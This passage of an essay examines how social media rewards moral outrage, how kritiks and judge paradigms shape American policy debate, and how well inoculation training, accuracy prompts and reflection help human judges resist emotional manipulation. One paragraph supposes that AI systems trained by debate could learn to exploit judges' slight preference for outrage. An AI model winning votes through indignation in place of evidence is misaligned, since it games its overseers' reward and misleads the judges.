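In the first round of the first experiment, people who had seen the outraged feed chose an outraged tweet with odds of about 5 to 1, while people who had seen the neutral feed leaned toward a neutral one. Outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups, and both groups chose them more often as the rounds went on. The neutral-feed group learned to do this faster, since it had chosen outraged tweets less often at the start.

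These results suggest a feedback loop. When an outraged post gets unusually many likes, its author expresses slightly more outrage the next day. Followers who see these posts come to regard that level of outrage as normal, so their own posts start from a higher level.

A debater who depends on a judge's vote may learn in the same way. This is a hypothesis, because a vote rewards a whole speech rather than a single post, and a debater who wins may not know whether the evidence or the indignation won the vote. AI systems trained by debate could practise for so many rounds that even a slight preference for outrage among judges would affect what the systems learn. In the second experiment, people who had seen the neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post more of them, which suggests that a judge who consistently voted against taboo framing might train debaters out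 of it.

The participants were trying to earn likes, so the experiments show that people can learn which posts a network rewards, but not that anyone became angrier. The Twitter study also measured what people wrote, which may be quite different from what they felt.

### Seeing more outrage than there is

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, tried to measure this difference. During American political disputes in 2020, they used software to find tweets with high or low levels of outrage. Within 15 minutes they messaged the people who wrote them, asking how outraged and how happy they had felt when writing. Other people, all Democrats or Republicans, then read the tweets without the writers' names and estimated both feelings.

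Readers of social media posts rated the writers as more outraged than the writers rated themselves, by about 0.6 points on a 7-point scale in all three studies. They didn't overestimate the writers' happiness. Readers who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage slightly more, though this explained only about 4 percent of the differences between readers.

It isn't clear who was mistaken. Authors may have exaggerated their anger when they tweeted to please their followers, in which case readers understood the words correctly, or they may have played it down when researchers from Yale asked. Either way, a reader who takes such posts at face value will think the authors are angrier than they admit.

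In two further experiments, some people saw an invented feed of tweets whose outrage readers tended to overestimate, and others saw tweets that readers judged more accurately. Both sets of tweets came from people who had reported the same amount of outrage. The first group thought that the network as a whole was angrier and more extreme, and that it disliked the other party more and was more accepting of hostile language.

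This matters for judges who worry that people will punish them for tolerating an offence. A legislator who learns what voters think from social media may fear punishment that few voters would carry out, and give in to a taboo that most hold only mildly.

Like and share counts can also affect readers directly. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics, according to new study* describes experiments in which researchers changed the numbers shown on posts. People consistently saw viral content as more threatening and were more likely to respond angrily to it. A high count can be useful evidence that others are worried, but the count itself may have caused their worry.

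### False news and altered feeds

An outraged post doesn't have to be true to get this reward. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues compared links from trustworthy and untrustworthy news sources on Facebook and Twitter. The untrustworthy sources provoked more outrage, and outrage increased the sharing of misinformation at least as strongly as the sharing of trustworthy news. People were also more likely to share a link without reading it if it provoked outrage. Reminding people to think about accuracy may do little in these cases, because someone who shares a story to condemn an opponent may not be trying to pass on information.

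The claim about death panels spread mainly through politicians and television, but it would suit social media well. Readers could share it to show which side they were on, and few would check it against the bill.

Platforms can weaken the loop by changing what people see. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Volunteers who were shown less content hostile to the other party or to democracy felt warmer toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who were shown more felt colder by a similar amount. The change is small, but it came from ten days of reordering posts on one platform. Unlike the Twitter studies, the experiment assigned feeds at random,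 so the feeds must have caused the difference.

### When outrage helps

Some of the wrongs that people condemn online are real. The video of the United Airlines passenger showed that he had been injured, and many people who had no other power over the airline could at least damage its reputation. Brady and colleagues, who trained their software partly on that episode, note that outrage also promotes cooperation and helps start collective action. Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, in *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, point out that people have used social networks to organize revolutions and draw attention to social issues, both of which depend on spreading moral content.

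Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) argue in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* that online attacks are partly attempts to enforce shared rules. In 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions, they found that people who used their own names were more aggressive than anonymous commenters. The opposite would be likely if attackers mostly relied on anonymity. People who believe they are defending a rule have less reason to hide. They may also want credit for it, and their use of real names doesn't show whether defending the rule or getting credit matters more to them.

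The same software was trained on tweets about white high school students in "Make America Great Again" hats who appeared, in a 2019 video, to harass a Native American man in Washington. Later footage suggested the encounter was more complicated, and several news outlets issued retractions. Someone who saw only the first video had much the same reason for anger as someone who saw the United Airlines video. In either case, people would have lost little by waiting for more footage, but platforms reward them for reacting while a story is still spreading.

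Outrage may also bring a cause attention without much practical help. Dolan (2025), in *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, reports a study of more than a million posts that linked to petitions on Change.org. Outrage helped the posts spread but didn't always lead to more signatures. Sharing takes almost no effort and reaches followers who may already agree, whereas signing takes a little more.

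Repetition can also weaken the anger that a campaign depends on. Effron and Brady argue that hearing the same information about a wrong repeatedly dulls people's emotional response, which can make them condemn it less (abstract reproduced in Lewis 2025, *Normalizing*). A campaigner with a just cause therefore has a reason to save outrage for the worst cases, even though each outraged post will probably get a few more shares.

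## Kritiks in competitive policy debate

In policy debate, an American school and college competition, a judge listens to both sides for about an hour and a half before voting, whereas people on social media can reward an outraged post without hearing anyone answer it. Even so, debaters have developed a formal argument, the kritik, that can win a round by condemning how the other team thinks or speaks.

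### How a round works

Each year the debate community adopts a resolution, a broad proposal for what the US federal government should do. The high school topic for 2025–26 was Arctic exploration (Willamette Week, *Local High School Debate Teams Win Big, Eye Nationals*, 2026). The affirmative team of two students proposes a specific plan within the topic, and the negative team attacks it. Both teams argue as if the government would carry out the plan, a convention called fiat. The negative usually argues that the plan would have bad effects (a "disadvantage") or that another plan would work better (a "counterplan").

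The teams give eight speeches in total and cross-examine each other. They read aloud quoted passages of evidence, called cards, which count for more than eloquence, according to *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024), a paper about a large collection of cards. Teams argue each side in half of their rounds, and any point a team doesn't answer counts as conceded, according to the Washington Examiner's *How high school policy debate predicted the culture wars*.

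The judge names the winner on a ballot. Judges publish "paradigms", statements of how they decide, on Tabroom, a website run by the National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA). Students read their judge's paradigm shortly before a round and adjust to it. Many paradigms concern only method. For example, one judge, a trial lawyer, asks for "quality evidence from qualified sources" and says she dislikes personal attacks, according to The Free Press' *At High School Debates, Debate Is No Longer Allowed*.

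### The steps of a kritik

In NFHS's *Introduction to Kritiks 2016* (2016), a set of teaching slides by the national federation of high school associations, a kritik has four parts. An invented round on the Arctic shows how they fit together. Suppose the affirmative proposes that the United States build icebreakers to survey the Arctic seabed, because Russia may otherwise dominate the region. The negative replies with a kritik:

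1. **The link.** The affirmative's case assumes that Russia is a threat.
2. **The harm.** Treating a country as an enemy makes it act like one. Russia will arm its own ships in response, and a conflict will become more likely.
3. **The alternative.** The judge should reject this way of thinking and treat the Arctic as a region that countries explore together.
4. **The priority claim.** The judge should settle this question before asking whether the icebreakers would work. No ship will sail because of the ballot, but the students really are learning how to think about other countries.

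Without the priority claim, the kritik is one more predicted harm that the judge can weigh against the survey's benefits. If the judge accepts the claim, the affirmative can lose even after proving that icebreakers would prevent a war.

One of the affirmative's three main replies is the framework argument, which holds that both teams prepared to debate what the government should do, so the judge should choose between the plan and current policy. NFHS, which dislikes kritiks, advises students to rely on this reply because a team that uses the philosopher Michel Foucault in every round will know his work better than its opponents do.

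A "permutation" adopts both the plan and the kritik. The affirmative could offer to build the icebreakers, stop calling Russia a threat, and invite Russian scientists aboard. If the judge can accept both together, the kritik is no reason to reject the plan. The negative would answer that without the threat there is no reason to build the ships.

The affirmative can also defend its assumption with evidence that Russia is dangerous. Or it can point out that American officials already talk about Russia this way, so voting against the icebreakers would not remove the harm.

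Objecting to threatening language is ordinary argument. Whether such language provokes other countries is a serious question in international relations, and a student who has to answer it may understand the plan better. The claim that the objection takes priority over the policy's effects is weak, because even a true objection to an assumption doesn't show that those effects are irrelevant.

### When the words are the offence

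*An Introduction to the "Kritik"* (Bennett, 1996), an article for high school debaters, sorts kritiks by whether they attack a way of thinking, a choice of words or a value. For taboo framing, it matters more whether the negative team argues that an assumption is wrong or that voicing it does harm.

Suppose the affirmative called the Arctic "empty". The negative could reply that people live there and that the survey would disrupt their hunting, which is a reason to change the plan. It could also say that the word erased Indigenous people, that hearing it hurt people in the room, and that a judge who voted for the affirmative would be telling them this was acceptable. The second reply would work equally well against an unrelated plan, such as one to build schools.

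The usual replies are now risky. Bennett suggests offering to drop the offending word while keeping the plan, but the negative can say the harm has already happened. A framework argument sounds as if the rules matter more than the people who were hurt. A student who says most of the Arctic is uninhabited repeats the offence.

In one of Bennett's examples, a word in the resolution can be read as racist. The negative argues that nobody should debate the resolution, because doing so would signal tolerance of the word. It offers no better wording, and hopes to win partly on the judge's "urge to punish" whoever used the word. The affirmative didn't choose the resolution and can't avoid it. The judge is also under pressure, because voting for the affirmative looks like tolerating the word.

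Some claims about harmful words are still open to argument. Another of Bennett's examples is the claim that debaters talk so much about nuclear war that they dull people to its horrors and make it more likely. This is far-fetched, but an opponent can dispute it without insulting anyone. A claim that a word has hurt someone present is much harder to dispute, because the main evidence is that person's own account, and questioning it can seem like a second injury.

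### From a new tactic to two national titles

Accounts of the kritik's origin differ slightly. Bennett dates its arrival in policy debate to 1991, while *The Kritik-Focus Model of Debate* (Smith, 2021) puts it in the 1980s. College debaters commonly used kritiks by the early 1990s, and high school debaters took them up later in the decade. *Post-Modern Critiques as Stratagems in the Policy Debate Discourse*, a 2000 article by Glass, a coach, called kritiks perhaps the most dramatic change in policy debate in ten years.

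Negative teams used kritiks first. Affirmative teams then began offering them in place of a plan, and some used them to criticize debate itself. The students in *Cross-X*, a book about a school debate team, slowed down their speeches, played music in rounds and stopped reading long passages from policy experts.

Georgetown won the National Debate Tournament, the main college championship, in 2012 with the help of a kritik, according to Elijah Smith. The following year Smith and Ryan Wash, of Emporia State in Kansas, became the first team to win both that tournament and the championship of the Cross Examination Debate Association. They won both finals with kritiks, arguing the affirmative side. Rutgers-Newark, which had no debate programme until 2008, won both championships in 2017. The National Debate Tournament's history of the event, *NDT Book 2020* (2020), describes debate in that decade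 as feeling at times like "two parallel activities", one about policy and the other about identity and the rules of debate.

### Who gains from kritiks

Smith argues that kritiks let students raise subjects that the usual topics leave out. Schools vote on the resolution, and he says that powerful traditional programmes vote as a bloc, so teams outside the bloc read the topic broadly to reach questions such as racism. He credits the approach with empowering Black and minority students. The book suggests that the new kinds of argument may also have helped women, who made up just over a quarter of the tournament's finalists in the 2010s, compared with 6.7 percent before. The evidence for this is loose, because some of the decade's most successful women were traditional debaters and many other things changed over the same period.

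Defenders also say that the old style had its own moral faults. Tiffany Dillard-Knox, who directs the University of Louisville's debate society, told Smith that "literally anything went" before kritik debaters objected. She mentions the Malthus argument, in which a team presents deaths as a useful check on population. A student whose relatives are among the expected dead has good reason to object to the argument's morality as well as its calculations, and an activity for teenagers can reasonably limit what they say to each other to win.

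People disagree about whether kritiks help poorer schools. In Slow Boring's *How critical theory is radicalizing high school debate*, the former debater Maya Bodnick argues that big, well-funded teams more often use kritiks to surprise opponents who have never encountered the philosophy. Former debaters commenting on the article recalled using kritiks to compete with large programmes, whose coaches kept the evidence on current policy up to date. Both could be true, because a kritik takes little work to prepare when a school can reuse it for years, but it is hard to answer the first time. The gap in resources remains wide. A Portland student who competed at the 2026 nationals told Willamette Week about facing top teams with four coaches typing out arguments around them.

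Smith regards the framework reply as a way to avoid the kritik. In the 2019–20 season, the Berkeley pair who won the award for the best overall record argued the negative about 40 times. Ten of those debates were against affirmative kritiks, and the pair used a framework or similar argument in all ten. Two other top-five teams never used one and developed more than 12 different answers to kritiks. Smith wants judges to set a higher bar for teams that open with framework arguments, so that students can't opt out of debates about race or gender.

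He has a point, because a framework argument is also a refusal to discuss what the other side has raised. But the reason behind it, that both teams need to know the subject beforehand to prepare, doesn't insult anyone. A student who wants to debate icebreakers after spending months on them isn't showing prejudice. Smith himself proposes that affirmative kritiks make a good-faith effort to stay within the broad topic, which would solve part of the preparation problem.

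### The dispute of 2023

Two former debaters took the argument to a national audience in 2023. One of them, Bodnick, watched the available recordings of semifinals and finals from 2015 to 2023 at the Tournament of Champions, an elite high school event. Critical theory, which most kritiks draw on, featured in about two-thirds of policy rounds. It also featured in almost half of the rounds in Lincoln-Douglas, another format, and in 12.5 percent of those in Public Forum, which was designed to be more accessible.

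Kevin Klyman, a former Public Forum competitor and coach, replied in the comments that nine tournaments have only 27 semifinals and finals in each format, and that some of the Public Forum rounds were never posted online. The 12.5 percent figure would match three of 24 recorded rounds. Bodnick had also counted 57 of 128 Public Forum judges at the 2023 tournament as willing to vote for critical theory. Klyman asked whether that included judges who disliked kritiks but would try to evaluate them fairly. He also said that inexperienced parents judge most Public Forum rounds, and that kritiks would usually lose in those rounds.

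His criticism is strong for Public Forum, but he declined to comment on the other formats. The figure for policy debate probably shows that kritiks were common at the top level, but it can't show how common they were at local tournaments or how many were about harmful words.

In The Free Press, James Fishback, who had left the NSDA to found a rival league, quoted judges who announced that certain positions would lose. One, a former national champion, wrote that she was a Marxist-Leninist-Maoist and would never vote for arguments that defended capitalism or Israel. Another promised to stop the round, award a loss and deliver a "stern lecture" if a student called immigrants illegal. A third had asked white students not to make arguments about harms that mainly affect people of color, though she later removed the request.

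Fishback also described a round from the 2022 Tournament of Champions about protecting water resources. One team mainly argued that an opponent's online post made the community unsafe. Someone on Twitter had asked for something morally disgusting that should be legal and accepted by society, and the student had answered with calling people racial or homophobic slurs. He later said he had missed the words about acceptance. The judge voted against him, writing that a debate space without racist or violent people was preferable to one with them. That preference, which few would dispute, doesn't establish that the student was racist or violent. Other judges stated publicly that they were willing to hear such accusations, which gives teams a reason to search their opponents' social media.

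Fishback picked striking examples, and he acknowledged that the publicity helped his league. He and Bodnick both quote the same Maoist judge, so their articles are not fully independent evidence. Most of the judges Bodnick quotes say only that they enjoy kritiks or will consider them, not that they would refuse to hear the opposing case. Fishback agrees that attacks on another student's race, sex or disability should disqualify the attacker, but he objects when judges extend such rules to vaguely defined arguments. One retired coach, who threatened in his paradigm to give a loss for any xenophobic or transphobic argument, told Fishback that he couldn't say whether particular arguments would count without the context of a round.

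The NSDA responded that judges should decide a round "as it is debated, not based on their personal beliefs". It added that the 47,000 paradigms on Tabroom expressed the judges' own views, and that schools could read them before hiring a judge. A few weeks later, Fishback found judges with similar paradigms at the NSDA's national tournament. A defender of competitive debate complained in *“Debate” is not an activity* that Fishback posted clips of kritiks out of context, to an audience quick to conclude that leftists had taken over school debate.

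The dispute has continued. Dad Saves America's *The Death of Debate—and a Reason for Hope*, an essay about a documentary in progress, links the state of school debate to the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, though a decline in school debate would not explain a killing. The NSDA still presents debate as training in civil discourse. More than 7,000 students entered its 2026 tournament, and it plans to reach 200,000 within five years, according to NSDA's *7,000 Students Descend on Richmond for the World's Largest Academic Competition* (2026).

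### What the judge's criteria do to each move

A trial judge can keep inflammatory material from the jury, but a debate judge is referee and jury at once. The value of an argument therefore depends heavily on the criteria the judge brings to the round:

| The judge | Kritik of an assumption | Claim that the words did harm | Framework reply | Defending the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares policies only | Weak, unless it shows a cost of the plan | Weak | Rarely needed | Useful if the plan depends on it |
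| Decides on what the teams argue | Strong if poorly answered | Strong if poorly answered | As strong as the reasons given for it | As strong as the evidence |
| Rules out certain positions | Strong against those positions | Strong against those positions | Often the safest reply | Loses |

Judges change a debate most when they refuse to accept a position. Bodnick reports that many left-wing judges will not accept the reply that capitalism is good, so students answer a Marxist kritik by arguing that Marxism isn't the most effective response to capitalism. Before these judges, the team making the kritik never has to defend its main premise, that capitalism is bad.

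A minority of such judges can change what everyone prepares. Suppose that a team has time to develop only one answer to the Marxist kritik. A defence of capitalism wins 60 percent of rounds before open-minded judges and none before judges who rule it out. A milder answer wins 45 percent before anyone. If r is the share of judges who rule out the defence, the milder answer is the better choice when:

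0.60 × (1 − r) < 0.45

This holds whenever r is above 25 percent. Debaters then stop making the better argument even in front of open-minded judges. The problem mainly affects small teams, because a team with four coaches can prepare both answers and choose after reading the judge's paradigm.

Removing these paradigms from Tabroom would leave the judges' preferences in place, and students would lose the warning. Choosing different judges can work, but it can create the same problem in reverse. In 2019, members who opposed critical theory won control of the board of the National Parliamentary Debate League, which runs another format, and chose championship judges who would not vote for kritiks. Bodnick reports with approval that kritiks became less common. But a team with a sound objection to a resolution's assumptions would have lost however well it argued, as would a team defending capitalism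 before the Maoist judge.

The NSDA's own rule suggests a better limit, under which judges could still publish how they weigh evidence, whether they follow fast speech and what conduct they will punish, but not which conclusions they will vote against. They could vote against a student who directs a slur at an opponent, but would have to hear a student who argues for stricter border control. A judge would still have to decide whether a remark was an argument or an insult, but only after hearing the student's answer.

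## Training and prompting human judges to resist emotional manipulation

A debate league can require its judges to hear every argument, but an outraged speech may still sway a judge who listens fairly. Psychologists have tried to help people resist manipulation by training them beforehand to recognize manipulative techniques, or by changing the conditions under which they decide, for example by reminding them to think about accuracy or giving them more time. Most of the experiments concern misleading posts on social media, so the results apply only partly to a judge choosing between two speakers.

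### Warning people in advance

The best-known training method is psychological inoculation, named by analogy with vaccination. A trainer warns people that someone will try to manipulate them, shows them a weak example of the manipulation, and explains what is wrong with it. When they later encounter real manipulation, they should recognize it and have an answer ready. Early versions prepared people for one particular argument, but many newer ones teach people to recognize a manipulation technique that can appear in arguments on any subject.

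*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes five animated videos, each about a minute and a half long, that the researchers made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. One warned about language that provokes outrage or other strong emotions. The others covered attacks on a person's character, scapegoating, false choices between two options, and arguments that contradict themselves. The examples were nonpolitical jokes, so that viewers wouldn't think the videos were taking sides.

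In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. The researchers wrote two versions of each post, one with the technique and one without, and each person saw one version, chosen at random. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better the people who watched a training video were than the others at telling the two versions apart.

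| Video | People | Spotting the technique | Judging what to trust | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 1,072 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, a year later with new people | 1,068 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Attacks on character | 1,083 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| False choices | 1,095 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 1,080 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the last two for scapegoating. The training helped people more with naming the technique than with deciding what to trust or share. Judges need the second skill more, because they can notice that a speech is inflammatory and still vote for the speaker out of anger.

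Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, and almost a million people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of these viewers were shown a single headline and asked which technique, if any, it used. A comparison group answered the same questions without having seen a video, bringing the total to 22,632 respondents. Viewers recognized the techniques about 5 percent more often on average, but the gain from the emotional-language video was below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest.

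One of the YouTube headlines described a sick old person who begged for help at a hospital and received "TERRIBLE medical care" after an "ENORMOUS wait". The correct answer was that the headline used emotional language. But if the story were true, readers would have good reason to be angry, and the right response would be to investigate the hospital. All the YouTube headlines used a manipulation technique, so the test couldn't show whether viewers had also become more likely to see manipulation in honest headlines.

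### Sharper judgment or more suspicion

People can catch more manipulation either by getting better at telling manipulative items from honest ones or by becoming more suspicious of everything, which leads them to flag more honest items too. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* explains that the theory grew out of wartime studies of radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft or static.

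In this theory, d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination, which is how well someone tells the two kinds of item apart, and c measures the threshold, which is how much evidence someone needs before flagging an item. Both use a function z, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 60 percent becomes 0.25 and 80 percent becomes 0.84. Percentages equally far below 50 give the same numbers with a minus sign, so 40 percent becomes −0.25.

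d′ = z(share of manipulative items flagged) − z(share of honest items flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of manipulative items flagged) + z(share of honest items flagged)]

Suppose that before training people flag 60 percent of manipulative items and 20 percent of honest ones, and that after training they flag 80 percent and 40 percent. Discrimination is then:

Before: 0.25 − (−0.84) = about 1.1

After: 0.84 − (−0.25) = about 1.1

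So people tell the two kinds apart no better than before. Only their threshold has moved, from 0.29 to −0.29, which means they flag items on weaker evidence. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a real improvement.

| | Before | After, more suspicious | After, better at telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative items flagged | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Honest items flagged | 20% | 40% | 20% |
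| Discrimination (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Mistakes per 100 items if 10 are manipulative | 22 | 38 | 20 |

A researcher who counted only the manipulative items would report a gain of 20 percentage points in both cases. But if most items are honest, the more suspicious group makes many more mistakes than it did before training.

Roozenbeek and colleagues compared the average ratings of manipulative and honest items, which is better than ignoring the honest ones, but Higham (2024) objects that this still mixes people's ability to tell the two apart with their threshold for flagging an item. For example, someone with the same d′ of 1.1 but a much stricter threshold might flag 31 percent of manipulative items and 5.5 percent of honest ones. The gap would fall from 40 points to about 26, although the person's skill hadn't changed.

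*How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied signal detection methods to earlier experiments on two online games, Bad News and Go Viral!. In Bad News, players learn about misinformation by spreading it, winning followers by impersonating people, provoking outrage and inventing conspiracies. In experiments where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made players call more headlines of both kinds false but didn't make them better at telling the two apart.

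This matters more if people are already too suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People distinguished true news from false quite well, and they erred more often by doubting true news than by believing false news.

Making judges more suspicious would hurt some debaters more than others. A judge who has learned to distrust anger will mark down an abolitionist or a lawyer for a burned customer along with the demagogue, and the calmer side will gain whether or not it is right.

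### The replies of 2025 and 2026

Defenders of inoculation answered with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both the inoculation games and the videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and neither made people more suspicious in general.

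Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If its materials share a flaw, such as false stories that are too easy to spot, more experiments won't remove it. He also mentions a 2024 study by an independent team led by Hoes, which found that training made people more sceptical without making them better at telling true stories from false ones.

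*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint on 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, contradicts Simchon and colleagues. It found that inoculation and media literacy lessons made people more likely to call information false but no better at telling true from false.

*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) followed up one of the game's best results. In an earlier study, 1,002 Indian adults distinguished true headlines from false ones much better after playing Bad News, but they all saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues recruited 150 Indian participants and gave half of them the sets in the reverse order. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination, participants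 scored 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it.

Their test was smaller than the original and could have missed a slight benefit. Like the original, it used only two true headlines and six false ones each time. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) explains why the choice of items matters. If the false items look believable at first and the true ones look doubtful, the game can seem to help even when it has only changed people's general readiness to believe.

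The evidence for the videos is better than the evidence for the games, and the videos probably make people slightly better at telling manipulative posts from honest ones, for the kind of post they were designed for. But in these tests the honest version of each post was also the calm version, so people may have learned that calm language is honest. A judge facing taboo framing has the harder task of telling outrage that fits the facts from outrage that doesn't. A fair test of this would include honest speakers who are furious and misleading ones who are polite.

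Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that people may learn more from sorting many examples, and finding out each time whether they were right, than from memorizing a list of warning signs. One such sign, polarizing language, also appears in reputable newspapers, so it doesn't identify false news by itself. Leder and colleagues added feedback exercises to the game Bad News and reported that players became better at telling real news from false, mainly because they got better at recognizing real news. Seabrooke and colleagues consider the improvement negligible, and the preprint's analysis found no significant effect of feedback.

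### How long the training lasts

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed 11,759 people for about a month in five experiments. A video on spotting manipulative emotional language improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones by 0.30 standard deviations at first and by 0.23 after 29 days. For people who also watched a short reminder of how to spot the technique nine days after the first video, the improvement at the end was 0.44. A video that repeated the warning about manipulation but not the explanation added almost nothing. The Bad News game had a large effect at first (0.78), but nine days later it was too small to distinguish from chance.

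The researchers conclude that the effect lasts as long as people remember what they learned, and that motivation matters less. But they also write that the effect of the videos lost significance within two weeks unless people had a reminder, which is less favourable than the 29-day result. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the effect of the same video declined within 48 hours.

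At the other extreme, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), funded by Google's Jigsaw, reports an effect that was still present after five months. It tested a short video as an advertisement on Instagram. Viewers were 21 percentage points better than a comparison group at identifying manipulation in a news headline, a far larger effect than the YouTube advertisements had. But only 806 people answered, the test used a single invented headline, and people who answer a quiz inside an advertisement may be unusually interested in the subject.

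If judges watched a video just before a school debate round, its effect would last through the round even by the shortest estimate. Jurors in a trial as long as Grimshaw's would need reminders, and the results of Maertens and colleagues suggest that the reminders should explain the technique again.

### Using the training without being asked

In most of these experiments, a question told people to look for manipulation. Judges following an argument would have to remember the training unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested this with the emotional-language video in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. Participants scrolled through a simulated social media feed where they could like or share posts, and partway through they watched either the training video or an unrelated one.

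In two experiments with real tweets, the training had no reliable effect on how long people looked at emotional tweets, or on whether they liked or shared them. In a third, which used the invented posts from the 2022 study and mixed emotional manipulation with the other four techniques, trained people shared the emotional posts as often as untrained people did. In a fourth, where emotional language was the only manipulative technique in the feed, training reduced sharing slightly (by 0.16 standard deviations).

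*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) offers more encouraging evidence. In a study of 2,430 people in Britain, inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation posts on a simulated platform.

In 2025 Roozenbeek and colleagues reported an inconclusive field test on Twitter. They ran two campaigns that showed the emotional-language video as an advertisement and found no meaningful change in what people posted. But because of the platform's privacy rules, only about 7.5 percent of the targeted accounts had received an advertisement. The researchers also found that they could get significant results in opposite directions by measuring the hours around the campaign differently, which is a reason for caution about other field studies.

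Like the participants in the laboratory, judges know they must evaluate what they hear. But taboo framing usually reaches them mixed with evidence and other kinds of attack, as in the feed where the training failed. A ballot question such as "Did either side condemn a position without answering it?" might therefore help them more than a video alone.

Judges may also think they don't need training. Johnson and Madsen (2024) found in *Inoculation hesitancy* that people rated themselves as better than average at detecting misinformation and expected inoculation to help others more than themselves. A court or league that made the training optional would probably miss many of the people who are most confident and least careful.

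### Reminding people to think about accuracy

An accuracy prompt, which is much shorter than a training video, asks people to consider whether something is true just before they decide what to do with it. Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, argued that people often share false stories because they are thinking about something else, such as how their friends will react, rather than because they believe them. The researchers sent private messages to more than 5,000 Twitter users who had recently shared links to untrustworthy sites, asking each to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. Over the next day, these users shared links of somewhat better quality.

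Pennycook and Rand (2022) then combined 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10 percent relative to people who saw no prompt. But in 2021, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated an earlier experiment on COVID-19 headlines and found no effect in their first group of participants, and only a small one after recruiting more. Roozenbeek and van der Linden also develop a competing method, so both sides have a stake in this dispute.

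In the preprint on 30 experiments, accuracy prompts had no significant effect on either discrimination or the threshold. They could still have a small effect on sharing, because a reminder may lead people to use a skill they already have without improving it. Paying people for correct answers improved their discrimination but did not change the threshold. That suggests lack of effort is part of the problem, but judges can't be paid for correct answers about kidney sales because there is no answer key.

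Accuracy prompts also suit only some kinds of taboo framing. A voter who asked whether the health care bill really created death panels might have checked. But a speaker who says that no decent company would put a price on a life may not have misstated any fact. A judge would need a different question, such as whether the same decision would have been right if the company had not written down a price. No experiment discussed here has tested such a question.

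### Looking at the question from a distance

Another method is self-distancing, in which people look at their own situation as an outsider would. Shortly before the 2008 US presidential election, Kross and Grossmann (2012), in *Boosting wisdom*, asked people with strong political views to think about what would happen if their candidate lost. Some imagined the events as an American living through them, and others as if they were living in Iceland. In another experiment, people considered their career prospects during the recession, either from their own point of view or as a distant observer.

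People who took the distant view were more likely to acknowledge that their knowledge was limited and that things might change. In the election experiment, they expressed less polarized attitudes and were more willing to join a political discussion group with members from both parties. The last result is useful because it shows what people agreed to do, not only what they said.

A judge could easily take a distant view by asking how the argument would look to someone from a country without the same taboo. Economists from abroad might see Ford's calculation as ordinary, and someone from outside India might find a rule about cows odd. But a distant view can also make real wrongs look smaller. A nineteenth-century judge who imagined how a slave-owning country would see abolition would have learned nothing about whether slavery was right. A better check might be to ask whether the same speech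 would seem fair if the opponent had given it.

The participants in these experiments were reasoning about their own worries, and nobody was trying to persuade them. Wiser reasoning, as Kross and Grossmann measured it, also doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since a humble and open-minded juror can still reach the wrong verdict.

### Giving people more time

Guthrie and his colleagues recommended giving trial judges more time, because the judges often gave the quick wrong answer to three trick questions. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether reflection changes moral views. In one experiment, people who answered the same trick questions before reading moral dilemmas were more willing to accept harming one person to save several others.

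Their second experiment is closer to a debate about a taboo. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who slept together once, used contraception and came to no harm. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that this was morally acceptable. The strong argument was that people evolved disgust at incest because it can produce unhealthy children, and that this reason doesn't apply when no child can result. It persuaded people more than the weak argument when they had to wait two minutes before answering, but not when they answered immediately.

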